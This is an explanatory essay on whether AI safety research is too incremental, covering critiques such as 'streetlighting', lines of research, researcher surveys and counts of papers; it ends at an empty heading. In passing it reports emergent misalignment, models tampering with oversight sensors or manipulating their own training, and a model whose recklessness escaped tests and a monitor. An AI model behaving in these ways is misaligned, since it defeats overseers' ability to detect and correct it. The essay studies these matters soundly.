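# Incremental and Novel Research in AI Safety

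## What counts as incremental work and what counts as new

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large, unintended harm. Researchers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, test them for deception, and try to understand their internal computations. They work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. For years, some of them, along with outside critics, have complained that the field settles on a few methods and produces small variants of them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a harsh version of this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He accused most of his colleagues of "streetlighting", or working on problems because they are tractable rather than because they most need solving.

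The complaint combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that work clusters on few methods, which anyone can check with a good list of papers and a fixed rule for sorting them. The second is that the variants add little. A list of papers can't establish this, since a topic may be crowded because it is productive. Testing it requires experiments that run the old and new methods on the same data, with equal tuning and several random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run). The third is that the clustering is a mistake. Judging this requires estimating what the same people would have found had they worked on something else.

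One can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. If the variants work very well at making today's chatbots behave, but the real danger lies in later systems that hide their aims, then the variants add a lot and the clustering is still a mistake. If nine variants in ten are worthless, but nobody can tell beforehand which one will matter, then most variants add nothing and crowding may still be sensible. Wentworth grants something close to this, that the pressures pushing researchers toward easy problems would operate whether or not those problems were the right ones.

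### Variants and kinds of novelty

An incremental variant changes one component of an existing method and keeps its problem, assumptions and tests. People who study industrial innovation use the word similarly. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) defines an incremental innovation as one that improves individual components of a product but keeps the core design and the links between components. If the product is a ceiling fan, a better blade is incremental, while central air conditioning is radical. A portable fan is harder to classify because it has nearly the same blade, motor and controls in a new arrangement, and a company that knows ceiling fans well may still struggle to make one. Xerox, for example, had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, yet it took almost eight years to answer its rivals' smaller machines and lost half its market share in the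 meantime.

Henderson and Clark were writing about manufactured products, so the analogy with research is limited, but three of their points also apply to AI safety. Incremental improvements can have very large effects over time, work built from familiar parts is not necessarily a variant, and the categories blur into one another.

Research can be new in its problem, method, mechanism or finding. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, includes examples of each, several of them from one episode. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained them further, on one narrow antisocial task such as writing code with hidden security holes. The models then misbehaved much more widely, giving harmful advice and voicing extremist sympathies, which nobody had trained them to do. Fine-tuning was already an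 ordinary technique, but the finding was new and is now called "emergent misalignment".

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later reported a new mechanism, in which features inside the model that correspond to personas control the effect. This would explain why a model that learns one bad behavior also picks up many others.

Inoculation prompting, a method two groups published under the same name in 2025, is hard to classify under any definition. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The idea is that the model learns to misbehave when asked rather than as a general habit, so the behaviour fades once the instruction is removed. The method counts as new under the definition above because it drops an assumption most people would not have noticed they held, that one should never ask a model for behaviour one is trying to prevent. A strict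 scorer could still call it a variant, since it adds only a line of text and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

AI control addresses a new problem with familiar methods, monitoring and testing. Most alignment work tries to give a model good aims. Control researchers instead assume that the model has bad aims and is actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they ask how to get useful work out of it while catching sabotage.

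New vocabulary can make old ideas look new to readers who know only one of the relevant literatures. Researchers who study the insides of models call a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things. Machine learning researchers outside the safety community had already studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement", and had developed methods for disentangling what a network represents. The overlap isn't total, and two groups using different terms for the same problem may each find something the other misses, but neither can use methods it hasn't heard of.

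None of these labels determines whether a piece of work is good. A common definition in the study of science, which *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) adopts, requires creative work to be both novel and useful. Usefulness is as hard to observe as novelty, because recognition sometimes comes only years later. Heinze (2012) describes scientific creativity in terms of a tension between originality and relevance, and counts new methods and new empirical phenomena as creative work alongside new theory. The kinds of novelty also seem to differ in whether they displace earlier work, which is a separate question from whether they are useful. Leahey and colleagues found in *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (2023) that new methods tend to displace earlier work and new theories tend not to, while new results show no robust pattern.

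Official standards for originality are looser than the complaint about variants suggests. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tells its reviewers that originality does not require a new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. By that standard, a paper showing that ten variants of a method perform alike could well be more original than a paper proposing an eleventh.

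### Normal science and fields without a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, wrote the best-known defence of small steps. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that most scientists spend their careers on "normal science", research that builds on a past achievement their community accepts as a model, or paradigm. He called much of it "mop-up work" and compared it to solving puzzles. It does not aim to find new kinds of phenomena, but he thought this narrowness was necessary because people who trust a shared framework will study a small piece of nature in a depth that nobody would otherwise attempt. In fields without a paradigm, researchers mostly collect whatever facts are easy to find. Before Newton, each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and argued with rival schools as much as he studied light. According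 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, this period ends when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that followers of the other schools join it. Benjamin Franklin's school did this in the study of electricity, largely by explaining the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

AI safety researchers have taken up this vocabulary, and Wentworth's essay partly laments that the field never moved from "pre-paradigmatic" to "paradigmatic" as he had hoped. Kuhn's account partly supports both sides. A long run of small variants is what a healthy science looks like if researchers converged because somebody had a success like Franklin's, but it is closer to collecting whatever facts are at hand if they converged without one. Counting papers is therefore not enough to distinguish the two situations. Kuhn's account is also harder to apply here because he set fields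 that exist to meet an outside need, such as medicine and technology, somewhat apart from the sciences that choose their own puzzles. AI safety has an outside need too, and a community can get steadily better at its puzzles without meeting that need.

### How the main lines of research arose

Agent foundations is one of the oldest lines of work in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out and promoted this mathematical approach, which aimed to understand in theory how an ideal agent would reason, decide and keep its goals before anybody built a powerful one. MIRI also drew up an agenda closer to machine learning, in which Taylor et al. (2016) described eight research areas, some about specifying the right values and some about tolerating errors. A solution had to work for systems far more capable than any then in existence, and it could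 not rely on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. Few repairs to a current model would meet that standard. MIRI later more or less declared defeat and turned to policy. One reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* commented that many people took this to mean that every approach of the kind was doomed, not only MIRI's.

Two other 2016 publications started from existing machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents, such as how to stop a system causing unwanted side effects. In November, Paul Christiano, a co-author of that paper, argued for work on what he called "prosaic" AI, meaning systems that match human abilities and are built with known techniques, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and thought it should probably be the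 largest focus of alignment research. He reasoned that people could start at once because the techniques already existed, and that if powerful AI arrived soon, when early safety work would matter most, it would be more likely to be prosaic.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could align a prosaic AI system. Christiano replied that it would be very hard to show that alignment was impossible, but that strong evidence of this would be valuable because it would change everyone's priorities. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he still expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did.

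"Prosaic" originally described the AI, not the research. In 2016 Christiano thought the existing alignment proposals were so far from working that nobody knew what code to write for them, and he was looking for an approach that would work however the unknown details turned out. This is quite different from arguing for small variants, although people later used the word for many of them.

Preference training became the central example. In its original form, people look at pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. The main model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games, and AI companies later applied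 the same idea to chatbots. In some versions, a model judges the answers instead of people. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the marked pairs directly. The previous edition of Arb's catalogue, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), lists other variants, such as IPO and KTO. Many such variants change little besides the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Incremental work can still be useful, as with DPO, which keeps the problem and the preference data but removes an entire model from the procedure.

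Interpretability researchers took another approach, trying to find out what a trained model is computing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's abilities well enough to use that knowledge in practice. Polysemantic neurons make this hard because each one responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time gives confusing results. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these things. It rewrites the model's internal activity at some point as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them off at any moment, then has to rebuild the original activity from the few that are on. Researchers look at the texts that switch a feature on and try to interpret it. They hoped to find the features for deception, for example, and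 monitor them.

Researchers soon developed variants of SAEs. Some change the rule that decides which features switch on, and others change how features of different sizes fit together. Enthusiasm has since cooled. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says researchers stopped hoping for one master technique after elaborate maps of model internals generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection. They now use a wide range of tools.

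The dominant approach today is iterative alignment, which makes AI systems safer by repeatedly finding and correcting faults in current models. The 2024 catalogue uses this name because its compilers doubted that the people doing the work would endorse "prosaic". Preference training is the main tool, and the teams that refine models at the big AI companies do most of the work. Arb Research put their number at over 500 full-time staff "in some sense". A research agenda is a set of projects that share an aim or a method, often across several organisations. Iterative alignment only just qualifies, since Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the companion page to the catalogue, describes it as enormous and leaderless.

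Incremental work has no leader, so nobody has had to write down its assumptions, and Arb Research had to supply a list. The list includes the assumptions that current language models might scale all the way to human-level AI, that change comes smoothly, and that a model is unlikely to deceive its trainers successfully without some earlier, clumsier attempts. If all of these hold, small corrections can add up to a safe system. But if a model can hide its faults from the tests, researchers won't know what to correct. Much of the disagreement over incremental work is about whether these assumptions are true.

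According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 overview, models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is weak evidence against the claim that the variants add little, because more capable models may follow instructions better for reasons unrelated to any particular variant.

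## What AI safety researchers say about their own field

### The streetlighting charge

Most of the argument over incremental work is among AI safety researchers themselves, often on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* is one of the bluntest criticisms of such work, but it contains almost no evidence that the field is streetlighting, or working on easy problems instead of important ones. Wentworth assumes that it is, because he says a proper argument would have to answer every researcher's defence of their own work and would run to hundreds of pages. He instead asks how a field could end up working on the wrong things without noticing.

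His main explanation is selection. Alice and Bob, two imaginary graduates, enter the field at the same time. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Alice comes to understand why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results, so he stays, and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's work makes a catastrophe less likely, but anyone can see that he has produced something. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob. The mechanism is simple enough to put into a numerical model, and it works even if everyone involved is honest and sensible.

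Wentworth tells a similar story about AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other's views leave some room to race. The company adopts the second, more convenient view.

He doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers drift toward easy problems before anyone has had time to select them. His example is Carol, who also starts on ELK. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, and the usual process of trying something, seeing what went wrong and fixing it would fail. She briefly wonders whether people could manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and flinches away to something easier. Afterwards she may justify the switch by saying that the easier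 version is still useful progress, or that her work only has to help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem.

Carol's justifications might be correct, which is a problem for this account. Wentworth says that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation, so nothing a researcher says in defence of their work could count against the theory. People who replied to him disagreed about whether researchers flinch at all. One pointed out that the community rewards people for describing new difficulties, which ought to encourage Carol to stay with hers. Another recalled researchers saying openly, five years earlier, that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to earn a living. Someone with friends at several safety organisations thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for solving the big problem.

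Wentworth's impression from many conversations was that researchers usually accept the problem he raises but still think their work is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. They could respond this way either because they are flinching or because they have thought about it and disagree with him.

His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and to keep them mostly separate from the existing field. He says that physicists tend to see ways to make progress on the hard problems where others see none, and gives the attendees of ILLIAD, a theory conference, as an example. But those attendees had already chosen to work on the hard problems, so they are weak evidence about what physicists in general would do.

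### New terms for old ideas

In 2024, Cleo Nardo suggested a simpler check, asking how often someone maintaining a glossary of AI safety terms would have to add an entry. An entry could be a technique, threat, phenomenon or research agenda, as long as it was new and people kept using it. Nardo felt that new entries used to emerge quite often but had stopped over the previous six to twelve months. Nardo's examples of entries included "gradient hacking", a 2019 term for a model that manipulates its own training, and a 2023 result in which researchers steered a language model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity.

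Nardo meant this as a measure of novelty alone, and novelty was a poor guide to what other people counted as progress. One reader, who wanted work that could form part of an eventual solution, gave gradient hacking only a 10–20% chance of qualifying. The result also depends heavily on when one looks. "Emergent misalignment" and "inoculation prompting" both came into use in 2025, so if new terms had stopped appearing, they soon resumed.

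Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community had repeatedly given old ideas new names. His most detailed example was the overlap between "polysemantic" neurons and the older literature on "entanglement". He also argued that working out what algorithm a network runs is a lot like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to match some behaviour, and that this field already had textbooks explaining why the problem is hard at scale. He thought detecting deception was almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden bad behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, typically by corrupting its training data. Of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability he had helped write, only four drew in significant part on work from the safety community, and only one covered "circuits", the community's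 favourite approach.

Some of Casper's examples are stronger than others. One reader objected that deception is a much fuzzier category than a trojan, since a deceptive model does not have to behave very differently when it sees a particular cue. Another doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points with similar experiments. Casper replied that the harm went beyond missing citations, because the separate vocabulary had caused confusion and redundant work. His evidence that the community was isolated is stronger than his evidence that its results were old.

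According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, some university researchers who study language models say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided".

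By October 2026 Casper's objection was mainly about usefulness. *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* (2026) reports that he considered mechanistic interpretability one of the least effective ways to pursue AI safety. Its author, who works on interpretability, found him surprisingly convincing. La Croix is a faintly flavoured sparkling water. In the author's caricature, one paper finds the "cheating direction" in a model and the next finds a correlation between two other things, and each result is unexpected and interesting but of little use by itself. The complaint is about small findings that really are new. The suggested remedy is to pick tasks where anyone can verify success and where succeeding requires real knowledge of how models work. This is almost the opposite of Wentworth's advice, since in his story visible results led Bob astray.

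DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now tries the simplest methods first and designs new ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, told Robert Wiblin that interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, although it still needed people. He once saw a low chance that it would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. His criticism is harder to discount than an outsider's because he has good reason to want his own subfield to grow.

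### "Fake" research

In May 2026 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called the field "fake". Max Nadeau, who has made grants in technical AI safety, disputed the word but agreed that more people should work on techniques that might scale. Their positions are closer than they sound, because "fake" implies that people are not really trying to solve the problem, and Nadeau could reject that and still think too few of them work on the methods that matter most.

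Ngo made a longer case that August in *What just happened?*, a history of how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic bent the concept of "alignment research" towards making AI more capable. His criticism goes further than streetlighting, which wastes researchers' time, because Ngo thinks some people tend to produce the opposite of what they set out to do. He did not claim to be confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. He included himself in the criticism, after discovering that he had once voted strongly against a post. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

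Ngo praised the early rationalist community, from which much of the field grew, for its intellectual clarity. One critic thought this was too generous and replied that part of this supposed clarity was a plan to build a safe AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher.

### The case for small steps

Thomas Kwa replied to Wentworth that people usually solve hard problems by working on related easier ones. If he is right, Carol's retreat to an easier problem could be ordinary good practice, as long as that problem resembles the hard one in the ways that matter.

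Another reader replied that many language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that missed the true essence of language. They were partly right about the networks of the time, but wrong to conclude that the networks represented no progress. The reader also guessed that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS were useless for building general AI, yet AI was advancing alarmingly fast. A critic therefore can't rule out good work in alignment just by pointing to the bad work and the incentives that produce it.

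Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but he worried that in alignment the bad work also spread most successfully. A reader replied that this had been true of AI as well. GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger. Researchers looked down on simply making models bigger because it wasn't novel, and so they ignored the incremental work that mattered most.

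Part of this disagreement is about time. Wentworth thought interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times longer than it seemed to have. Another critic believed the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems through collective streetlighting (working on whatever is easiest to make progress on), but would take far too long.

Researchers who defend incremental work often point to how AI has developed. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article from early 2026, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that researchers can develop safeguards incrementally alongside the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, thinks alignment has turned out to be easier than people feared, because researchers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive, and learn from their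 mistakes. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models need a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. He was confident enough to quit his safety job in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

The article gives other reasons for optimism. Models pick up a good deal of human values from their training text, unlike the game-playing systems that shaped earlier fears. Researchers can also deliberately misalign models, known as "model organisms", to study the problem and test remedies. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

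In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. Lessons from current models would then carry over, and he doubts that a safety approach showing no signs of working now will succeed later. If he is right, research that ignores current models to reach the "real" problem is riskier than research that studies them.

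Some researchers deliberately choose the more tractable problems. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four leaned towards something quite different. Two of the seven thought the field should concentrate on systems like today's, however likely human-level AI was to resemble them, because nobody can run experiments on an AI from a future paradigm. Wentworth might call this another rationalisation, but it is at least a considered argument.

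### Whether results from current models carry over

The two sides mostly disagree about whether methods that work on current models will still work on much stronger ones. Wentworth judges work by whether it would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. He thinks most prosaic work would no longer be relevant.

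People can learn from mistakes only if they survive and notice them. Garriga-Alonso's reasons are mostly about survival. Carol worries that tampered sensors could keep people from noticing mistakes, and gradual progress doesn't remove that worry, because a model could get better at hiding its faults as it gradually improves.

Several of the people Transformer interviewed concede much of this. Leike said that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has found that simple methods for supervising stronger models work better than he expected. But he predicts that many things will start to break down once models are very superhuman.

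According to a LessWrong post from October 2026, automated tests failed to reveal how reckless Anthropic's Mythos 5 model could be, and the company's Opus 4.8 model, working as a monitor, failed to flag some bad behaviour it could probably have recognised. People eventually found these problems, as defenders of iteration would expect, but it would be much more worrying if a model's first serious failure were irreversible.

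A collection of imperfect safeguards could still be reliable if they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss one fault in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss a given fault only one time in a thousand, but if the same weakness defeats all of them, together they will still miss one in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) studies this problem by listing potential failure modes and examining which apply to which alignment techniques. Variants of a single method seem especially likely to fail together because they share the same assumptions.

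Researchers can believe that small steps carry over and still doubt that they will be fast enough. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that the field has made real progress on language models and guesses that the work is about 10–20% done. It still concludes that alignment is not on track to be ready before superintelligence, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate.

### Surveys of researchers

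Posts and interviews show which arguments some researchers find convincing, but not how many researchers agree. Surveys can help estimate that number, although the results depend heavily on who chooses to answer. Surveys can't establish whether the variants add little, because that requires a controlled comparison rather than respondents' opinions.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, run in early 2024 by AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment. The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. They used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements, including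 one that alignment research is on track to solve alignment.

Respondents generally did not think the field was on track. In a later open letter, AE Studio wrote that fewer than one in ten believed current methods would solve the core problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The letter calls them "top alignment researchers", which is generous given that they were people who answered an open forum post. There could also be several reasons for this result besides incrementalism. For example, a respondent could think the field is working on the right things but is too small or too late.

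Respondents generally did not think that current research agendas covered the plausible approaches well, which is more relevant to the criticism that work clusters on a few methods. Yet they were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and least excited about theory. They also predicted each other's preferences accurately, which is some evidence against the idea that researchers crowd into popular topics because they overestimate how much their colleagues admire those topics.

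Berg and colleagues guess that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. This explanation is close to Wentworth's story about Bob. However, AE Studio had a stake in the answer because it wanted to pursue the kind of work that respondents ranked low.

The sample is also small compared with the group the critics have in mind. Arb Research counted over 500 full-time staff in iterative alignment alone, so the 125 respondents would be less than a quarter of that group even if they all belonged to it. LessWrong readers who fill in a survey about the state of the field may well be less satisfied with it than others in the field.

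Of the 17 experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, nine thought the community relied too much on abstract theoretical arguments about AI risk. Four made the same criticism of the research itself, mostly past research, and four said that people in the field did not think independently enough. These numbers are minimums, since McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. Hubinger defended the older theoretical work on the grounds that researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, which is a serious gap in evidence about whether the field has done too much theory.

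A February 2026 survey covered 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. The organisers asked which areas most needed significantly more resources and let each person choose up to three. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. The organisers did not ask whether technical research had become too incremental, so respondents may have thought that it already had enough money, or that politics had become more urgent.

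One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, then given them reading that promoted some of the priorities they later endorsed. The critic guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. A defender replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before doing the reading.

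## Counts and maps of AI safety research

Checking whether AI safety work clusters on a few methods requires first deciding what counts as a safety paper and how to sort it. Several groups have mapped the field since 2020, but they disagree about which topic is the most crowded, mostly because they defined the field's scope differently.

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early count, found that research activity had risen sharply since 2015, most of the technical problems were still open, and very few people were studying concrete policies. The field has since grown large enough to sort into much finer categories.

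### Papers and staff per agenda

Arb Research's 2025 catalogue, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, has the most fine-grained categories. According to Shallow Review, the compilers collected over 3,000 links, including every arXiv preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment work. A language model filtered the links and assigned each a provisional agenda, but it systematically left things out, so people went through the remaining links by hand and sorted them again. The compilers also tried using a model to derive the list of agendas from the papers, but the results weren't very good, so they kept their own list.

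Mistakes remained. AE Studio complained that its three listed papers had correct links but titles that a language model had apparently made up. Errors like this barely affect the totals, but they make any single entry less reliable.

Excluding entries for whole companies, the catalogue lists 772 papers and posts under 74 agendas. Some items appear under several agendas, so the number of distinct works is smaller. The largest agenda is red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see what goes wrong, with 57 items. Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, has 44, tests of model capabilities have 34, reverse engineering of networks has 33, and control has 22. These five agendas contain about a quarter of the items, while 43 agendas have fewer than ten.

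The compilers also estimated how many people work full-time on many of the agendas, and these estimates are quite different from the item counts. Iterative alignment has over 500 staff, but the two entries named after it list only 18 items. Safeguards, meaning the classifiers and monitors that block harmful outputs while a model is in use, have more than 100 people and six items. The Learning-Theoretic Agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents, also has six items, from three people. Theorists mainly produce papers, while many people at AI companies spend their time improving a model that the company sells. The field is therefore probably more concentrated by staff than by papers, and paper counts are most likely to miss the work that critics most often call incremental.

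### A worked measure of concentration

One way to summarise the catalogue is to ask how many equally large agendas would be as concentrated as the real ones. Let s be an agenda's share of all the items. Square each share, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

effective number of agendas = 1/Σs²

The sum Σs² is the chance that two items drawn at random with replacement come from the same agenda. If four agendas have a quarter of the items each, the chance is one in four and the effective number is 4. If one of the four has 97% of the items and the others have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.06.

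In the 2025 catalogue, red-teaming's share is 57/772, or 7.4%, which squares to 0.0055. Sparse coding's share is 5.7%, which squares to 0.0032. The squared shares of all 74 agendas add up to 0.0239, and the smallest agendas add almost nothing to that total. The effective number of agendas is therefore 1/0.0239, or about 42.

How diverse the field looks depends heavily on how the compilers divided one agenda from the next. The table below regroups the same 772 items.

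| Grouping | Categories | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming split into three equal agendas | 76 | 6% | 49 |
| The catalogue's own agendas | 74 | 7% | 42 |
| Sparse coding and reverse engineering merged | 73 | 10% | 35 |
| All 14 interpretability agendas merged | 61 | 26% | 12 |
| Only the catalogue's seven main sections | 7 | 29% | 4.5 |

Merging interpretability into one category cuts the effective number from 42 to 12, even though the papers are the same. Someone who works on interpretability may well see 14 different problems there, while a critic who thinks the approach is a mistake sees one. The formula can't determine which count is right because it treats all agendas as equally different, when sparse coding and reverse engineering are closer to each other than either is to debate.

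An effective number is more useful for comparing two years or two fields under the same sorting rule. The catalogue can't show whether AI safety is becoming more concentrated. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the compilers estimate that the field grew only around 20% a year, so most of the increase must have come from a more thorough search. The compilers also rewrote much of the list of agendas between editions.

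### Conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted the AI safety papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva wanted to test whether AI safety neglects harm to Black people, but the data also help measure how concentrated the research is. Silva used a language model to screen 69,290 titles and abstracts for papers mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A second pass dropped papers in which safety was a side issue and assigned each of the remaining 2,182 a main topic from a list of 19.

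Interpretability accounted for 35% of these papers, red-teaming for 19% and alignment training for 18%, for a total of 72%. The effective number of topics is 4.9.

Much of the gap between this number and the catalogue's 42 comes from Silva's use of fewer categories, rather than from greater concentration. Silva also sorts the 19 topics into seven broader groups, which have an effective number of 4.1, close to the 4.5 for the catalogue's seven sections. In both cases the three largest headings hold 79% of the work. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the headings don't match. Still, two quite different collections of papers both suggest that most safety research falls under a few broad headings.

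Silva's count and the catalogue differ most on newer topics. Silva found two papers on AI control in six years of conferences, while the catalogue lists 22 items in one year. Control researchers may publish mostly in preprints, workshops and blog posts, which Silva left out, or the language model may have filed their work under another topic. Either way, someone who read only conference proceedings would think that hardly anyone worked on control. The same caution applies to Silva's finding that control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk together made up only 1.3% of safety papers.

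The boundary of the field is also uncertain. When a second language model classified a sample of papers by whether safety or ethics was central, its labels matched the first model's 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after a standard correction for chance. That correction lowers the score sharply when most papers fall into one category, as they did here, and another statistic showed higher agreement.

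Silva found that almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people. Topic labels hide this kind of clustering, because researchers can work on many different topics and still test nearly everything in the same way.

A concentration measure also can't reflect work that nobody does. Only eight of the 2,182 papers mentioned race and none named a Black community, but race isn't one of the 19 topics, so this gap doesn't affect the 4.9.

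### Reviews with broader definitions

Robustness is the largest topic when the reviewer defines safety more broadly. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed the references from 11 influential papers. They screened almost 2,800 papers and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, and included work on training classifiers with mislabeled examples. The smallest of their eight risk types was "undesirable behavior", which included papers that discuss existential risk directly and theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards.

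They used this to argue that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. But they had searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and searching for "robust" will naturally find many papers on robustness. Silva put the robustness of narrow models in a separate class, so most of that work is not among the 2,182 safety papers. Many people who complain about incremental work in AI safety wouldn't count it as safety research either.

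Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later added 1,397 papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers to their original 383 in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They compared the resulting 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories from a list of 56 kinds of safety risk and 70 kinds of remedy.

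The most common group of risks was misspecified systems, which includes poor modelling choices, overfitting and unreliable benchmarks. The most common group of remedies was robustness, including resistance to attacks. Monitoring, evaluation and mechanistic interpretability were also prominent. Each paper could have up to three labels, so the category counts overlap, and the effective-number formula would need a rule for dividing a paper between its labels.

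Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to measure how similar the abstracts in the two fields were. Similarity increased over time, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They suggest that the fields may really be converging, but that AI writing tools may also be making papers in both fields sound alike.

### Papers from AI companies

Company research is harder to map because companies choose what to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month. The company entries in the 2025 catalogue list 21 items for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 12 for OpenAI, six for Meta, and none for xAI or the Chinese companies. These numbers are far smaller than the number of staff who work on iterative alignment.

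*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a wider definition and counted 255 corporate and 438 academic papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025. These were 20% of the corporate papers on generative AI and 14% of the academic ones. The corporate papers concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Companies published little about risks that appear after deployment, even though they presumably have the best data on them. This fits the complaint that companies prefer safety work that also improves their products, but the pattern would be the same if they studied deployment risks and kept the results private.

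### Crowding in computer science

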